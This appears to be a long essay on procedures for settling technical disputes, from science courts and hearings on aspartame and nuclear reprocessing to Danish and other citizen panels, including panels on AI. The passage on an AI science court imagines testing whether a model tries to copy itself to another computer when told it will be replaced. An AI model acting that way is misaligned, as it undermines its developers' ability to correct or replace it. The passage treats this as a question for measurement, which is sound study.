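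Kantrowitz replied that a court could take on the wider issues as long as it considered only their factual basis. That would have helped with some of them, such as how much electricity the region would use in ten years, which is a hard question but a factual one. It would not have settled whether a farmer should have to give up a field to supply that electricity, because that is not a factual question.

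About 250 people attended a meeting on the science court proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, came round to supporting a trial run. Within months Jimmy Carter had replaced Ford, and his White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought that politicians were happy to promise a science court during a campaign but did not want an institution that would limit how they could state the facts. Mazur partly blamed the name "science court", which journalists had invented and which reminded people of Galileo's trial.

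Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the Minnesota case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the argument was still among scientists, but not once the public had joined in. If so, the court would work best in disputes that attract the least attention, not in ones like nuclear power, which its proponents had in mind.

### What happened when a hearing went ahead

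A hearing on fusion energy fits Banks's conclusion. In the spring of 1977, US energy officials had to choose among 11 unconventional designs for a fusion reactor. They appointed advocates for each design and critics to look for its weaknesses, and a panel scored each design on its physics, engineering and appeal as a power source. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, told Physics Today that some critics had not taken the job seriously. But he also said that critics sometimes came to support the advocates when they produced convincing evidence.

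This is the best example of resolution in the science court's history, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The Department of Energy could insist on the procedure, as Kantrowitz pointed out, while Perpich could not. Few people outside the field cared which designs won. The panel was deciding what to fund, not whether to expose anyone to a danger, and it included plasma physicists as well as scientists from neighbouring fields.

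A hearing on the risks of the sweetener aspartame came closer to Kantrowitz's plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame in 1974. The approval drew objections from John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how amino acids affect animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal legal hearing in exchange for a board of three outside scientists. According to the FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), Olney, the manufacturer Searle and the agency's own food bureau all nominated candidates. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980.

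The board had to consider two possible harms. It rejected the first, brain damage from the amino acids in aspartame, on strong evidence. An adult weighing 60 kilograms would have to swallow about 600 tablets, or drink 24 litres of sweetened drinks, in one sitting to reach even the cautious blood level set to protect a fetus. The second was brain tumours. The board thought that rat studies had not ruled these out, and that the evidence even suggested aspartame might cause them, so it withdrew approval until Searle did more tests.

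Olney, Searle and the food bureau then each contested the parts of the decision that had gone against them. In July 1981 the FDA's commissioner upheld the finding on brain damage, overturned the one on tumours and approved the sweetener. The hearing had produced a careful record and a decision, but its main participants still disagreed.

The legal test made this more likely because Searle had to establish a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless. Two people could agree on all the rat data and still disagree about whether the remaining doubt was reasonable. The FDA had also asked the board whether to allow aspartame, a question that Kantrowitz's court would have refused to answer.

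The FDA can still use this procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979) was in force in July 2026 and lets the commissioner decide when a board would serve the public interest. Outside government, Kantrowitz ran small hearings at Dartmouth and Berkeley on the chemicals at Love Canal and on missile defence, and the University of Washington reviewed a cattle growth hormone in a similar way. Mazur thought these were excellent teaching exercises and recommended keeping the science court in universities.

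### Does a science court need judges?

Mazur eventually decided to drop the judges. In every trial, nobody could settle the claims that opponents still disputed at the end, usually because the data did not exist. Judges would only have written "not answerable" beside each claim. A referee could draw up the lists of agreed and disputed facts without judges, which would make the procedure a kind of mediation. It would also be close to an adversarial collaboration, although the opponents would produce a list instead of a study.

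Removing the judges would answer several of the critics at once. Richard Talbott, quoted by Jurs, saw a contradiction in the search for judges, because anyone competent to follow the argument would probably have a firm opinion already. Without judges there would also be no verdict to gain the false authority that other critics feared, and no reason for funders to abandon researchers who had lost. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan a serious attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Kantrowitz's safeguard was to let any ruling lapse when new evidence appeared, but newspapers and ministers might not notice that it had lapsed.

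Field was less sure that mediation would be enough. The side that benefits from the status quo has little reason to bargain unless it might otherwise lose, and giving someone the power to declare the evidence inadequate could create that risk. He compared this with lawsuits in Ontario, where only about 5% of cases reach trial.

An episode in medicine supports him. In 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer, and reported that the mere possibility of one had led the medical societies to agree on guidelines. This is weak evidence because the editor was describing the effect of his own proposal, but it is consistent with the power line case, where the experts faced no such threat and declined to appear.

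Judges also seem more useful when a claim is false than when it is uncertain. The aspartame board had good enough data to reject the fear of brain damage. Mazur's trials may have contained few false claims because his experts dropped or reworded their worst ones before the end. With a less scrupulous advocate, a ruling might have been the only way to remove a bad claim from the list.

### Is cross-examination the wrong tool?

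In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff rejected the adversarial approach altogether. She argued that the science behind regulation is especially easy to challenge because researchers often produce it under a deadline, across several disciplines and without settled standards. A motivated opponent can therefore always find an assumption to attack. People who negotiate an interpretation together are more likely to agree on it than people trying to discredit each other.

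She compared four American decisions. In one, the FDA asked an expert panel to review the evidence on sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe reactions in people with asthma. After a public meeting, the panel changed its advice from warning labels to a ban on some uses, such as on salad-bar vegetables. The ban met no serious opposition.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fared worse with Alar, a plant growth regulator. Its staff thought Alar posed a significant cancer risk, but a scientific panel, acting rather like judges, found all the animal studies flawed. When the manufacturer's new tests seemed to confirm the danger, the EPA attracted bad publicity. The public came to believe an environmental group's own estimate of the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar.

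The other two cases were aspartame and an air quality standard for ozone. The EPA's second ozone review went better than its first, after the agency let its advisers discuss questions on the border between science and policy. Jasanoff acknowledges that the agency's methods had also improved between the two reviews.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the chemical. Jasanoff also judges success mainly by whether people accepted the result, which favours negotiation. But a friendly panel can reach a comfortable conclusion that is wrong, and the unpopular Alar panel may have been correct about the early studies even if the chemical was dangerous. Her evidence supports the claim that negotiation makes decisions legitimate more strongly than the claim that it gets the facts right.

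She also objects to a strict division between facts and values. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore dismissed the science court largely for the same reason. Kantrowitz answered that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", and suspected that Gore did not want to. Mazur replied more carefully, accepting that values influence all science. He wanted to remove only the blatant ones, which lead supporters and opponents of a policy to report different facts.

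### Windscale and Gorleben

Two European hearings dealt with plans to reprocess spent nuclear fuel, which means treating it chemically to recover plutonium and unused uranium. Both were narrower than the national consultations some countries have held on nuclear power as a whole, but broader than a science court because they also considered whether to build the plant.

The Windscale inquiry opened in north-west England in June 1977. British Nuclear Fuels wanted to reprocess fuel from Britain and abroad at its Windscale site, now called Sellafield. Mr Justice Parker, a High Court judge, heard evidence for 100 days with the help of two technical assessors, while lawyers and objectors cross-examined the witnesses. He recommended approval, and Parliament agreed in 1978.

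The sociologist Brian Wynne, who had taken part on the objectors' side, analysed the inquiry as a ritual in his book *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He thought its courtroom manner made a political choice look like a neutral finding of fact. Many objectors doubted they could trust the nuclear industry, or disliked the kind of future the plant would commit the country to. To be heard, they had to turn these worries into factual claims about, for example, radiation doses or fuel supplies. The judge could then find the claims mistaken, and the original worries seemed to disappear with them.

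Wynne's account explains why so much evidence persuaded so few opponents. Several had praised how Parker ran the hearing but then felt that his report dismissed their case. But if the ritual was meant to make the decision acceptable, it failed with the people who had watched it most closely. It may have worked better on politicians and the public, who knew mainly that a judge had listened to both sides. Wynne was also not a neutral observer, and a hearing that serves as a ritual can still reach the right answer.

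The case for the plant relied partly on a forecast that cross-examination could do little to test. Supporters expected to need the plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use. The plant began operating in 1994, the year Britain shut down its last fast breeder reactor, and closed in 2018.

The German nuclear industry wanted to build a reprocessing plant and a waste repository at Gorleben in Lower Saxony. The state's premier, Ernst Albrecht, invited about 20 critical scientists, many of them from abroad, to review the plans. These critics then faced the plans' defenders at a public hearing in Hanover, which began on 28 March 1979 and lasted about a week. The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired it, but no scientific panel gave a ruling. Albrecht listened to the experts and decided for himself, much as the Minnesota farmers had wanted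 Perpich to do.

In May he announced that a plant could in principle be safe enough but that this one was politically unfeasible. He sided with the defenders on the main factual question, though he wanted some changes that the critics had argued for, such as storing the incoming fuel so that it would stay cool without pumps. His decision gave the critics the outcome they wanted without resolving the dispute over the facts.

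It is hard to say how much the hearing contributed. The accident at Three Mile Island happened on the day the hearing opened, and three days later around 100,000 people demonstrated in Hanover against the plant. The accident cannot be the whole explanation, because the industry later started to build a reprocessing plant in Bavaria and did not abandon it until 1989. Opposition in Lower Saxony was probably decisive. The accident must have strengthened that opposition, and the hearing may have too, by showing that qualified scientists shared the protesters' doubts.

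The two hearings suggest that the format matters less than whether the person holding the hearing has to deal with the consequences of the decision. Parker's inquiry was more like a court, and Albrecht's had more distinguished critics. But Parker only had to write a report, while Albrecht had to govern a state in which tens of thousands of people were marching.

### Climate red teams and a court for AI

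A committee of the American Physical Society held something close to Kantrowitz's panel in January 2014, as part of a review of the society's statement on climate change. The physicist Steven Koonin chaired the committee, whose members were not climate researchers. They spent a day questioning six climate scientists, three of them known for doubting parts of the mainstream view, and the society published the transcript. Koonin concluded that the science was much less settled than people claimed, and said so in the *Wall Street Journal* that September. The society's new statement, adopted in 2015, still said that human influence on the climate was increasingly dominant. People who heard or read the same testimony reached different conclusions, and Koonin, who had served as a judge, became an advocate for his.

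In 2017 Koonin proposed a "red team" exercise, in which one group of scientists would criticise an official climate assessment and a "blue team" would defend it. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, wanted to hold one, but the White House stopped him. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by Koonin and four other researchers critical of mainstream climate science. More than 85 scientists, in effect a volunteer blue team, replied with a rebuttal of over 400 pages. The department disbanded the group of five in September after two advocacy groups sued. The official who commissioned the report had chosen only the red team, and the exchange had no agreed list of facts, no cross-examination and no judge.

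A science court on AI would probably get stuck where Marino and Becker first did, on claims that no observation could refute. "AI could cause human extinction" is one such claim, with the same form as "fields can cause biological effects". "Engineers will make AI safe" can't be refuted either, because it specifies no date or test.

A referee could press both sides to settle a narrower question. They might disagree, for example, about whether a particular model would try to copy itself to another computer in at least 1% of trials when told that its developers were about to replace it. If the model made no attempt in 300 independent trials, the judges could reject the claim of at least 1% with about 95% confidence, since a model that tried 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of making no attempt (0.99³⁰⁰). They could publish this result within weeks, but it would apply only to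 that model under those conditions, not to the future systems that the debaters in Toronto were arguing about.

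## What do panels of ordinary citizens do to a dispute?

Citizen panels on technology grew out of a format for experts. In 1977, a medical journal's editor suggested a science court on the controversy over X-ray screening for breast cancer. That year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a different procedure to address it, the consensus development conference. Denmark later adapted the conference by replacing the expert panel with laypeople, according to Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*.

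At an NIH conference, a panel of experts hears two days of testimony, takes comments from the audience, and then withdraws until every member accepts the same statement. The organisers choose questions that evidence can answer, mostly about whether a treatment is safe and effective (*SEaRCH™ expert panel process*).

The aim was to change what doctors do, which researchers can measure. For a study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1987, RAND Corporation researchers read the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State and checked whether their care had followed the recommendations of four conferences. The table shows the results for four recommendations, as Sox reported them in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*.

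| Recommendation | Followed in the year starting 24 months before | Followed in the year starting 12 months before | Followed in the year starting 9 months after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the breast and nearby lymph nodes in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women try labour after an earlier caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
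| X-ray the coronary arteries of patients with unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

The receptor test was the only one of the four that doctors used significantly more after the conference than before it. But they were already adopting it. Its use had risen by 24 points between the first two years, and it rose by only another 8 afterwards. The advice on labour after a caesarean looks like stronger evidence of an effect. Its use reached 29% by the last period, compared with about 20% if it had kept rising at 5 points a year. However, that projection rests on only two early data points, too few for a reliable forecast, and Sox reports no measurable effect.

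Across all the recommendations, practice improved more slowly after the conferences than before them. The conferences had been moderately successful at reaching the right doctors, so ignorance of the advice can't fully explain the slowdown.

Anyone who had only compared receptor testing before and after the conference would have mistakenly credited the conference with the increase. Claims that citizen panels led to later laws could be wrong for the same reason, and there is no equivalent of the thousands of medical records to check them against.

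### How the Danish version works

Denmark set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies. The Board held its first lay consensus conference in 1987 and had held 22 by 2002. Its procedure changed slightly over the years. The steps below combine the accounts in the Board's *Consensus Conference* and the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which favours public participation.

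1. The Board picks a topic that Parliament will soon consider. A steering committee, which might include a scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and a campaigner, oversees the project.
2. The Board advertises in newspapers or writes to 1,000 to 2,000 people at random. Typically 100 to 200 reply. It chooses about 15 of them, with a mixture of ages, jobs, education and home regions, and rejects people with special knowledge of the topic or a stake in it.
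3. Over a first weekend, the panel discusses a background paper and starts to write its own questions.
4. Over a second weekend, it finishes the questions and helps to choose the experts who will answer them. These include representatives of interest groups as well as scientists.
5. The public part begins, often in the Parliament building. Each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes, and the next day the panel cross-examines them.
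6. The panel withdraws to write a report of 15 to 30 pages. The experts may correct factual errors in it but have no say over its opinions.
7. The panel presents the report to the press, and the Board sends it to members of Parliament.

The panel's members have different qualifications from the judges in Kantrowitz's science court. The panel may also consider facts and values together, and it writes its own questions. The Minnesota farmers would probably have preferred this, since they objected to a court that would consider their health but not their land. But the organisers choose the topic and commission the background paper, so they have a good deal of influence over what the panel asks.

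The panel is also less representative than it looks. If 2,000 people receive a letter and at most 200 reply, at least 90% have not volunteered, and those who remain are people willing to give up three weekends to question experts. Fifteen people are also too few to measure public opinion, even if they are drawn at random. In a country evenly divided on GM food, a random panel of 15 would have about a 30% chance of splitting at least two to one either way.

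Readers can easily mistake a unanimous report for public opinion, although the Board doesn't claim that its panels are a scientific sample. The Board's guidelines make unanimity more likely by allowing minority opinions only where members differ very widely.

### Did the panels change Danish policy?

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament then excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, Parliament banned irradiation of all foods except dry spices. The Wilson Center credits the conferences with influencing both decisions, as well as limits on employers' and insurers' use of genetic tests.

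The order of events fits this account, but it would also fit if Parliament had already been heading that way. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) reports that campaign groups had started a public debate about gene technology before the 1987 conference. The same campaign could have led to both the conference and the funding decision. To tell whether the report influenced Parliament, one would need to know how members intended to vote before they read it, or to find a recommendation in it that nobody else was making and that later became law.

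The GM food conference of March 1999 shows how easy it is to credit a panel with too much. Its 14 members wanted strict risk assessment, full information for consumers, protection against monopolies, and more public research so that regulators could match the manufacturers' expertise, but they did not ask for a ban. They saw few direct advantages in GM food at the time but thought some might emerge (Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*).

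Three months later, Denmark joined France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in calling for the European Union (EU) to suspend new approvals of GM crops. The panel's demand for stricter rules may have encouraged the Danish government, but Greece, Italy and Luxembourg took the same position and had never held a consensus conference. Chen found no information on whether the panel's recommendations entered Danish policy. Lassen examined parliamentary debates on GM food in 2002 and 2015 in *Listened to, but not heard!* and concluded that they failed to represent core public concerns.

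The best evidence of influence comes from members of the Danish Parliament. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, a study of 13 conferences, Joss (1998) surveyed members by post, interviewed some in depth and commissioned a representative poll of the public. According to Guston, Joss credited the 1989 conference on the human genome with leading to legislation and found that other conferences had influenced discussions within parties and in Parliament. Several members reached for conference reports that they kept on their office shelves.

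This is good evidence that politicians knew about the reports and found them useful, but weaker evidence that the reports changed their votes, because few politicians would tell an interviewer that they ignore ordinary citizens. Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them, and that it works best where civil society is strong.

The wider public was less engaged. By 1995, after eight years of conferences, about 35% of Danes were familiar with the process. That is a lot for a procedure involving 15 people at a time, but people who knew about the panels may not have known what any of them decided.

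The Wilson Center also cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy more than other Europeans did theirs. By then the Board had begun to subsidise local debates on biotechnology, which eventually numbered more than 600 and reached far more people than the conferences. Danes may also have supported the policy because it was fairly restrictive.

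Although the Board was popular with members of Parliament, the government dissolved it in 2011. A private foundation now carries on its work.

### Why other countries copied it

At least 19 consensus conferences had taken place outside Denmark by the end of 1999. Marris and Joly count 12 on genetic technologies, ten of them on GM food and farming. Most of these came after 1996, when American farmers began to grow GM crops on a large scale and the harvest reached foreign shops. The Danish Board had intended its panels to consider a technology while the important choices were still open. Marris and Joly think governments elsewhere mainly wanted a way out of a controversy that their usual procedures had failed to contain.

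If governments tend to convene panels when they are losing an argument, the panels' influence is even harder to measure, because such a government is likely to change its policy with or without a panel. Convening panels at that point also suggests unrealistic hopes for what they can do. *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) observes that official documents often recommend public deliberation as a way to resolve controversy without explaining how it would do so. The paper traces the Danish search for consensus to a national political tradition, which other countries could not acquire by copying the panels' timetable.

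Britain held a conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, before most of the dispute over GM crops. A government research council paid £86,000 for it, and the Science Museum ran it. Parliament's science office had no official role, although its director sat on the steering committee. The critic Derrick Purdue asked whether anyone was obliged to pay attention to the result. *Open Channels* (Kass 2001), a report by the same parliamentary office, later listed "clear ways to show how dialogue has informed decision-making" among the requirements for success. The conference did not prevent the dispute, which led the government to hold the much larger GM Nation? debate in 2003.

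### What did the French panel add?

France offers the best-documented case. In June 1996 it was the only EU country to vote for a new insect-resistant GM maize, which 13 others opposed. By November 1997 the policy was in disarray, and a new left-green coalition faced pressure from Green voters at home and from the United States, which wanted to sell GM crops in Europe. The government announced at a single press conference that farmers could grow the maize and that it would hold a public debate on GM crops in the form of a consensus conference. Environmental groups complained that the debate was meant to make people accept a decision ministers had already taken.

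The organisers had six months instead of the usual 12. They kept companies and campaigners off the steering committee. They hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel because they feared that pressure groups would plant members if they advertised in newspapers. Several environmental groups suspected the organisers of favouring biotechnology and refused to take part.

Both sides underestimated the panel. Its members interrupted their instructors during the preparatory weekends and made experts return to points they had glossed over. One newspaper ran the headline "Citizens discourteous in the face of specialists". In June 1998, after questioning 27 experts, the panel spent 20 hours writing a report that many observers summarised as "yes but".

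Comparing the report with the government's position before and after it gives a better test of influence than the Danish cases do.

| Subject | Government, November 1997 | Panel, June 1998 | Government, July 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | Precise labels for consumers | Reliable labels, and separation of GM and other products throughout the food chain | Labels and a national tracing system |
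| Risk assessment | Open the expert committee to consumer and environmental groups | Give representatives of society a part in the committee | Reform the procedures and make them more transparent |
| New crops | Approve only maize until the debate is over | Part of the panel favours a moratorium until its conditions are met | Approve two more kinds of maize, with a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape |

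The government's policy changed little after the conference, though it went somewhat further on labelling, as the panel had wished. The clearest disagreement was over antibiotic resistance genes used as markers in GM plants. The panel asked companies to stop using them, but the government decided to consider them case by case. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who ran the conference, finished his own report six days after the panel's. He had spent eight months consulting more than 200 people, mostly experts, so the panel is unlikely to have changed his mind much.

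Marris and Joly conclude that the conference reinforced an emerging policy and gave it "important added legitimacy" among officials who had not all accepted it. The conference also gave the government a respectable reason to delay decisions for several months. This supports the sceptics' view of such events, though not its most cynical version. The government had asked for something close to the panel's position before the panel existed, and it might have been embarrassed if the 15 citizens had rejected the whole idea.

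The conference did not settle the dispute. While people waited for the panel, new campaign groups formed, supermarkets took clearer positions and the national agricultural research institute published its first dossier on GM crops. Activists later quoted the panel's sentence about a moratorium but left out its condition. A year after the conference, France was leading the campaign to suspend approvals across the EU.

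A panel's freedom also depends on who defines the subject. The French organisers gave the panel's instructors a list of themes to cover, drawn from Le Déaut's interviews with experts. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the French panel with a Swiss one on electricity held a month earlier, and argues that the initial framing largely determines how democratic such a conference can be.

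### Three panels in one month, and one with no effect

In March 1999, Denmark, Canada and Australia each held a consensus conference on GM food. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the three. The Australian panel included an artist, a stockbroker, an engineer, a tarot reader and a furniture maker. Hendriks (2005) writes that the panel's report stunned politicians, officials and even its own members.

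In several countries, people with no background in genetics have questioned experts and written sensible reports about GM food. This surprised the French organisers as much as the Australian politicians. But a panel can perform well and still have no effect beyond its own meetings, as happened with the first American one.

That panel met near Boston in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. Its organisers telephoned about 1,000 people at random but found only nine of the 15 members that way and recruited the rest through posters and community groups. The members received $100 a day for seven days, questioned experts and wrote a four-page statement. The whole project cost about $64,000.

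Guston and his students then interviewed 37 people, including all but one of the panel members and all but two of the 16 experts. He looked separately for effects on decisions and on how policymakers thought. The interviewees agreed most widely that the panel had not changed any law, regulation or budget. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, the panel's subject was too broad to help with the detailed rules that remained, and only two people connected with the federal government had a formal role in the project. The organisers had mainly wanted to find out whether the format would work in the United States.

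Guston found slightly more effect on thinking. None of three congressional contacts had learned anything about telecommunications, but one said colleagues had discussed consulting citizens about another bill. They never did so. Of the 12 people who replied to an email survey, three said the panel had influenced their views on telecommunications and six said it had influenced their views on citizens' role in technical decisions. Most of those six already favoured public participation, and nine of the 12 had heard of the panel through the newsletter of an institute that promoted it.

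This is a small study of an unusually weak panel that did not deal with a risk. But it has an advantage over most accounts of the Danish successes, because Guston asked nearly everyone involved what had changed and was willing to report that nothing had.

### How do experts fare under lay questioning?

In May 2003 a Danish citizen panel questioned 19 experts about environmental economics, which puts a price on environmental damage so that governments can compare it with the cost of preventing it. Blok attended the conference and describes in *Experts on public trial* (2007) how the economists, nearly half of the experts, lost ground.

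The discount rate gave them particular trouble. This is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost for each year until it occurs. Damage worth $1 million in 50 years counts as about $228,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, but about $54,000 at 6%. A $100,000 policy to prevent that damage would be worthwhile at 3% and wasteful at 6%, even if everyone agreed about the damage.

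The economists treated the choice of rate as a technical matter. Then an environmental sociologist who had experience with their survey methods proposed a rate of zero, knowing that this would wreck their calculations. The economists had to answer her, and their answers revealed how much they disagreed with each other. In its report, the panel said that economists seemed to disagree about the rate, and asked for agreement on one so that nobody could manipulate the results. It wrote that "money isn't everything" and accepted environmental economics as a practical tool only under certain conditions.

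Cross-examination worked here roughly as its supporters hope. The panel learned that one of the experts' numbers, which looked objective, depended on a disputed choice. It would have been much less likely to learn this from a single economist's lecture.

The experts seem to have learned less. The project's coordinator told Blok that panel members lost some respect for the economists because of their "inability to listen to their concerns". In an informal survey afterwards, some economists complained that the citizens would not listen. Blok argues that the economists failed because they never acknowledged the values built into their work.

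He may be right, but he could not observe the panel's private discussions and had to infer its reasoning from the report. The sociologist's skill as a speaker, and not only her arguments, may have influenced the panel. Parts of the report repeat her presentation almost word for word, and Blok thinks she used the drama of the occasion better than anyone else. The panel may also have arrived suspicious of environmental economics, which many Danes associated with government spending cuts and with Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists.

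Parliament's environmental policy group did not discuss the report. The coordinator called this lack of interest unusual, and Blok attributes it to the government's existing commitment to environmental economics.

### Do the members change their minds or polarise?

A panel's joint report can't show how many members changed their minds, or in which direction. Researchers have to survey members individually before and after the panel deliberates to find that out, as in a deliberative poll.

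Psychologists have often found that when people who lean the same way discuss a subject, they end up leaning further that way. If this happened in a citizen panel, its report would exaggerate whatever the members believed when they arrived.

The US National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008 provides some evidence that citizen panels can avoid group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens the view most members already hold. The forum brought together 74 people at six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities, including ones based on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. They met in person at the beginning and end, and online in between. Most started out expecting the benefits to exceed the risks, but they became less sure of this as they learned more, whereas polarisation would have made them more enthusiastic.

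Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb, two of the researchers behind the forum, had earlier studied polarisation in citizen deliberations on nanotechnology. They argued that careful structure, with balanced information and trained facilitators, can largely prevent polarisation. Both men helped develop this kind of event, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Without discussion, balanced information can divide people. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Americans on nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Some read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Among those who didn't read the paragraphs, people with individualist, hierarchical values and people with egalitarian, communal values had similar views. Among those who did, 86% of the first group thought the benefits would exceed the risks, compared with 23% of the second.

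The two findings are compatible. Kahan's participants read alone and could concentrate on whichever paragraph suited them, while panel members had to explain themselves to people with other values. If that explains the different results, the mix of values on the panel matters more than the quality of the briefing, and a panel whose members all share an outlook could do more harm than good. But the experiments differed in so many ways that this remains a guess.

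### Citizen panels on AI

Since 2023, organisers have applied these methods to AI, mostly to ask how companies and governments should manage it. They have given much less attention to the claim that AI could cause extinction, which the Munk debaters argued about.

During the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to a series of fringe events about AI. The panel questioned speakers and wrote recommendations, including one for a global body to govern AI, in which citizens would take part. The panel had no formal role at the summit.

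Belgium held a larger panel while it chaired the EU's council of ministers in early 2024. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and reported to the government on what they wanted from European AI policy. As in France in 1998, the panel met after the main decision had been made. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023. The panel's report could no longer affect whether the EU had such a law, but it could still affect how officials applied it.

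Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023, with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became more positive about AI's effects after discussing it. Meta, which makes chatbots, sponsored the poll, and the questions covered matters such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would have reacted to a weekend discussing catastrophic risks. Members of the 2008 forum became less positive about human enhancement after their discussions.

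The clearest use of public input came from an exercise without discussion. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers trained both models and compared them, so the public's effect on the result is clear, as it was not in Denmark. But the participants never questioned an expert or had to answer an objection, and the company remained free to ignore their rules in its products.

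A government can also promise to follow the panel's result, as South Korea's did for a 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. Some legislators are wary of deliberative processes. The polling agency Savanta surveyed members of the UK's four legislatures in mid-2025 for Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians' perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026). More than a third of the MPs who responded said they would not take part in a deliberative process. In Scotland and Wales, about three-quarters of respondents said they would consider it, but fewer than half of the Welsh respondents thought such processes could improve trust between the public and democratic institutions.

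## What did Britain's national debate on GM crops achieve?

Unlike a consensus conference, GM Nation? was open to anyone in the UK. It ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and about 20,000 people went to its meetings. A team of academics observed it from the inside and compared its results with a representative survey, so there is good evidence of how well these volunteers represented the public's views.

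### Why the government asked the public

By 2001 British policy on GM crops was in trouble. The BSE ("mad cow") crisis had damaged trust in official science, unlabelled GM soya had arrived in Europe, and scientists had argued in public about whether GM potatoes were safe. The government had begun large field trials to see how GM crops affected farmland wildlife, and protesters had attacked the sites. An advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, then recommended a wide public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*).

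Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in 2002 and set up two expert studies to run alongside the debate. A scientific panel would review the evidence on the points that worried the public, its deputy chair explained in *The GM Science Review* (Dalton, 2003). The prime minister's Strategy Unit would study the costs and benefits of growing or not growing GM crops over the next 10 to 15 years. Coates (2003), who presented the Strategy Unit's study, said it did not try to pre-empt the public debate.

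The experts could do little to inform the public debate either, because both reports came out in July, after at least four of the debate's six weeks had passed.

The government pledged to take lay views into account along with expert advice, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, but it did not pledge to follow them. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* adds that nobody made clear how the debate would influence the decision, which made participants cynical. Some of the government's own advisers called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the debate could look like a public relations exercise, as Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* The budget later rose to £500,000.

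### How people took part

An independent steering board, with members from across the range of opinion on GM crops, ran the debate. It wanted the public to choose the questions. In November 2002 it held nine workshops, eight of them for people with no previous involvement in the subject, and used what they said to prepare the booklets and questionnaire. The main debate had three parts:

- Anyone could attend the open meetings. There were six national ones, with about 1,000 people in total, about 40 that councils and other large organisations hosted, and more than 600 local ones. The last figure is an estimate based on what local groups said they planned to do.
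- Anyone could fill in a feedback form, on paper or online. The board received 36,557.
- The board recruited 77 people for ten "narrow but deep" groups, excluding anyone already engaged with the issue. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read whatever they liked about GM crops and kept a diary.

The forms produced the headlines. The campaign group GMWatch republished the official analysis of them in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Analysts read the written answers on a random sample of 2,045 forms and found that 54% of people never wanted GM crops grown in the UK. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. On the full set of forms, 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food and 8% were happy with it. (Just Food put the second figure at 2%, apparently confusing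 two questions.)

The ten groups were less certain. They wanted to delay the growing of GM crops rather than ban it permanently, and they could see possible benefits such as cheaper medicines. By their second meeting they had become more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, especially to long-term health.

### How the evaluators judged it

The evaluators came from several British universities and research institutes, and the board could not afford to pay them. They used three definitions of success. The first was the board's own list of objectives, which the board wrote down partly because the evaluators had asked for it. The evaluators received the list only after the first workshop, and found many of the objectives, such as being "innovative", impossible to measure. The second definition came from participants, whom the evaluators asked what had been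 good and bad about the events. Many participants judged a meeting by whether they had learned anything.

The third was a list of nine criteria that Gene Rowe, one of the evaluators, had drawn up with Lynn Frewer in 2000 from earlier writing on public engagement. In *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008) explain how they applied the list to the national meetings. The last column of the table combines the evaluators' findings with other facts about the debate.

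| Criterion | What it requires | GM Nation? |
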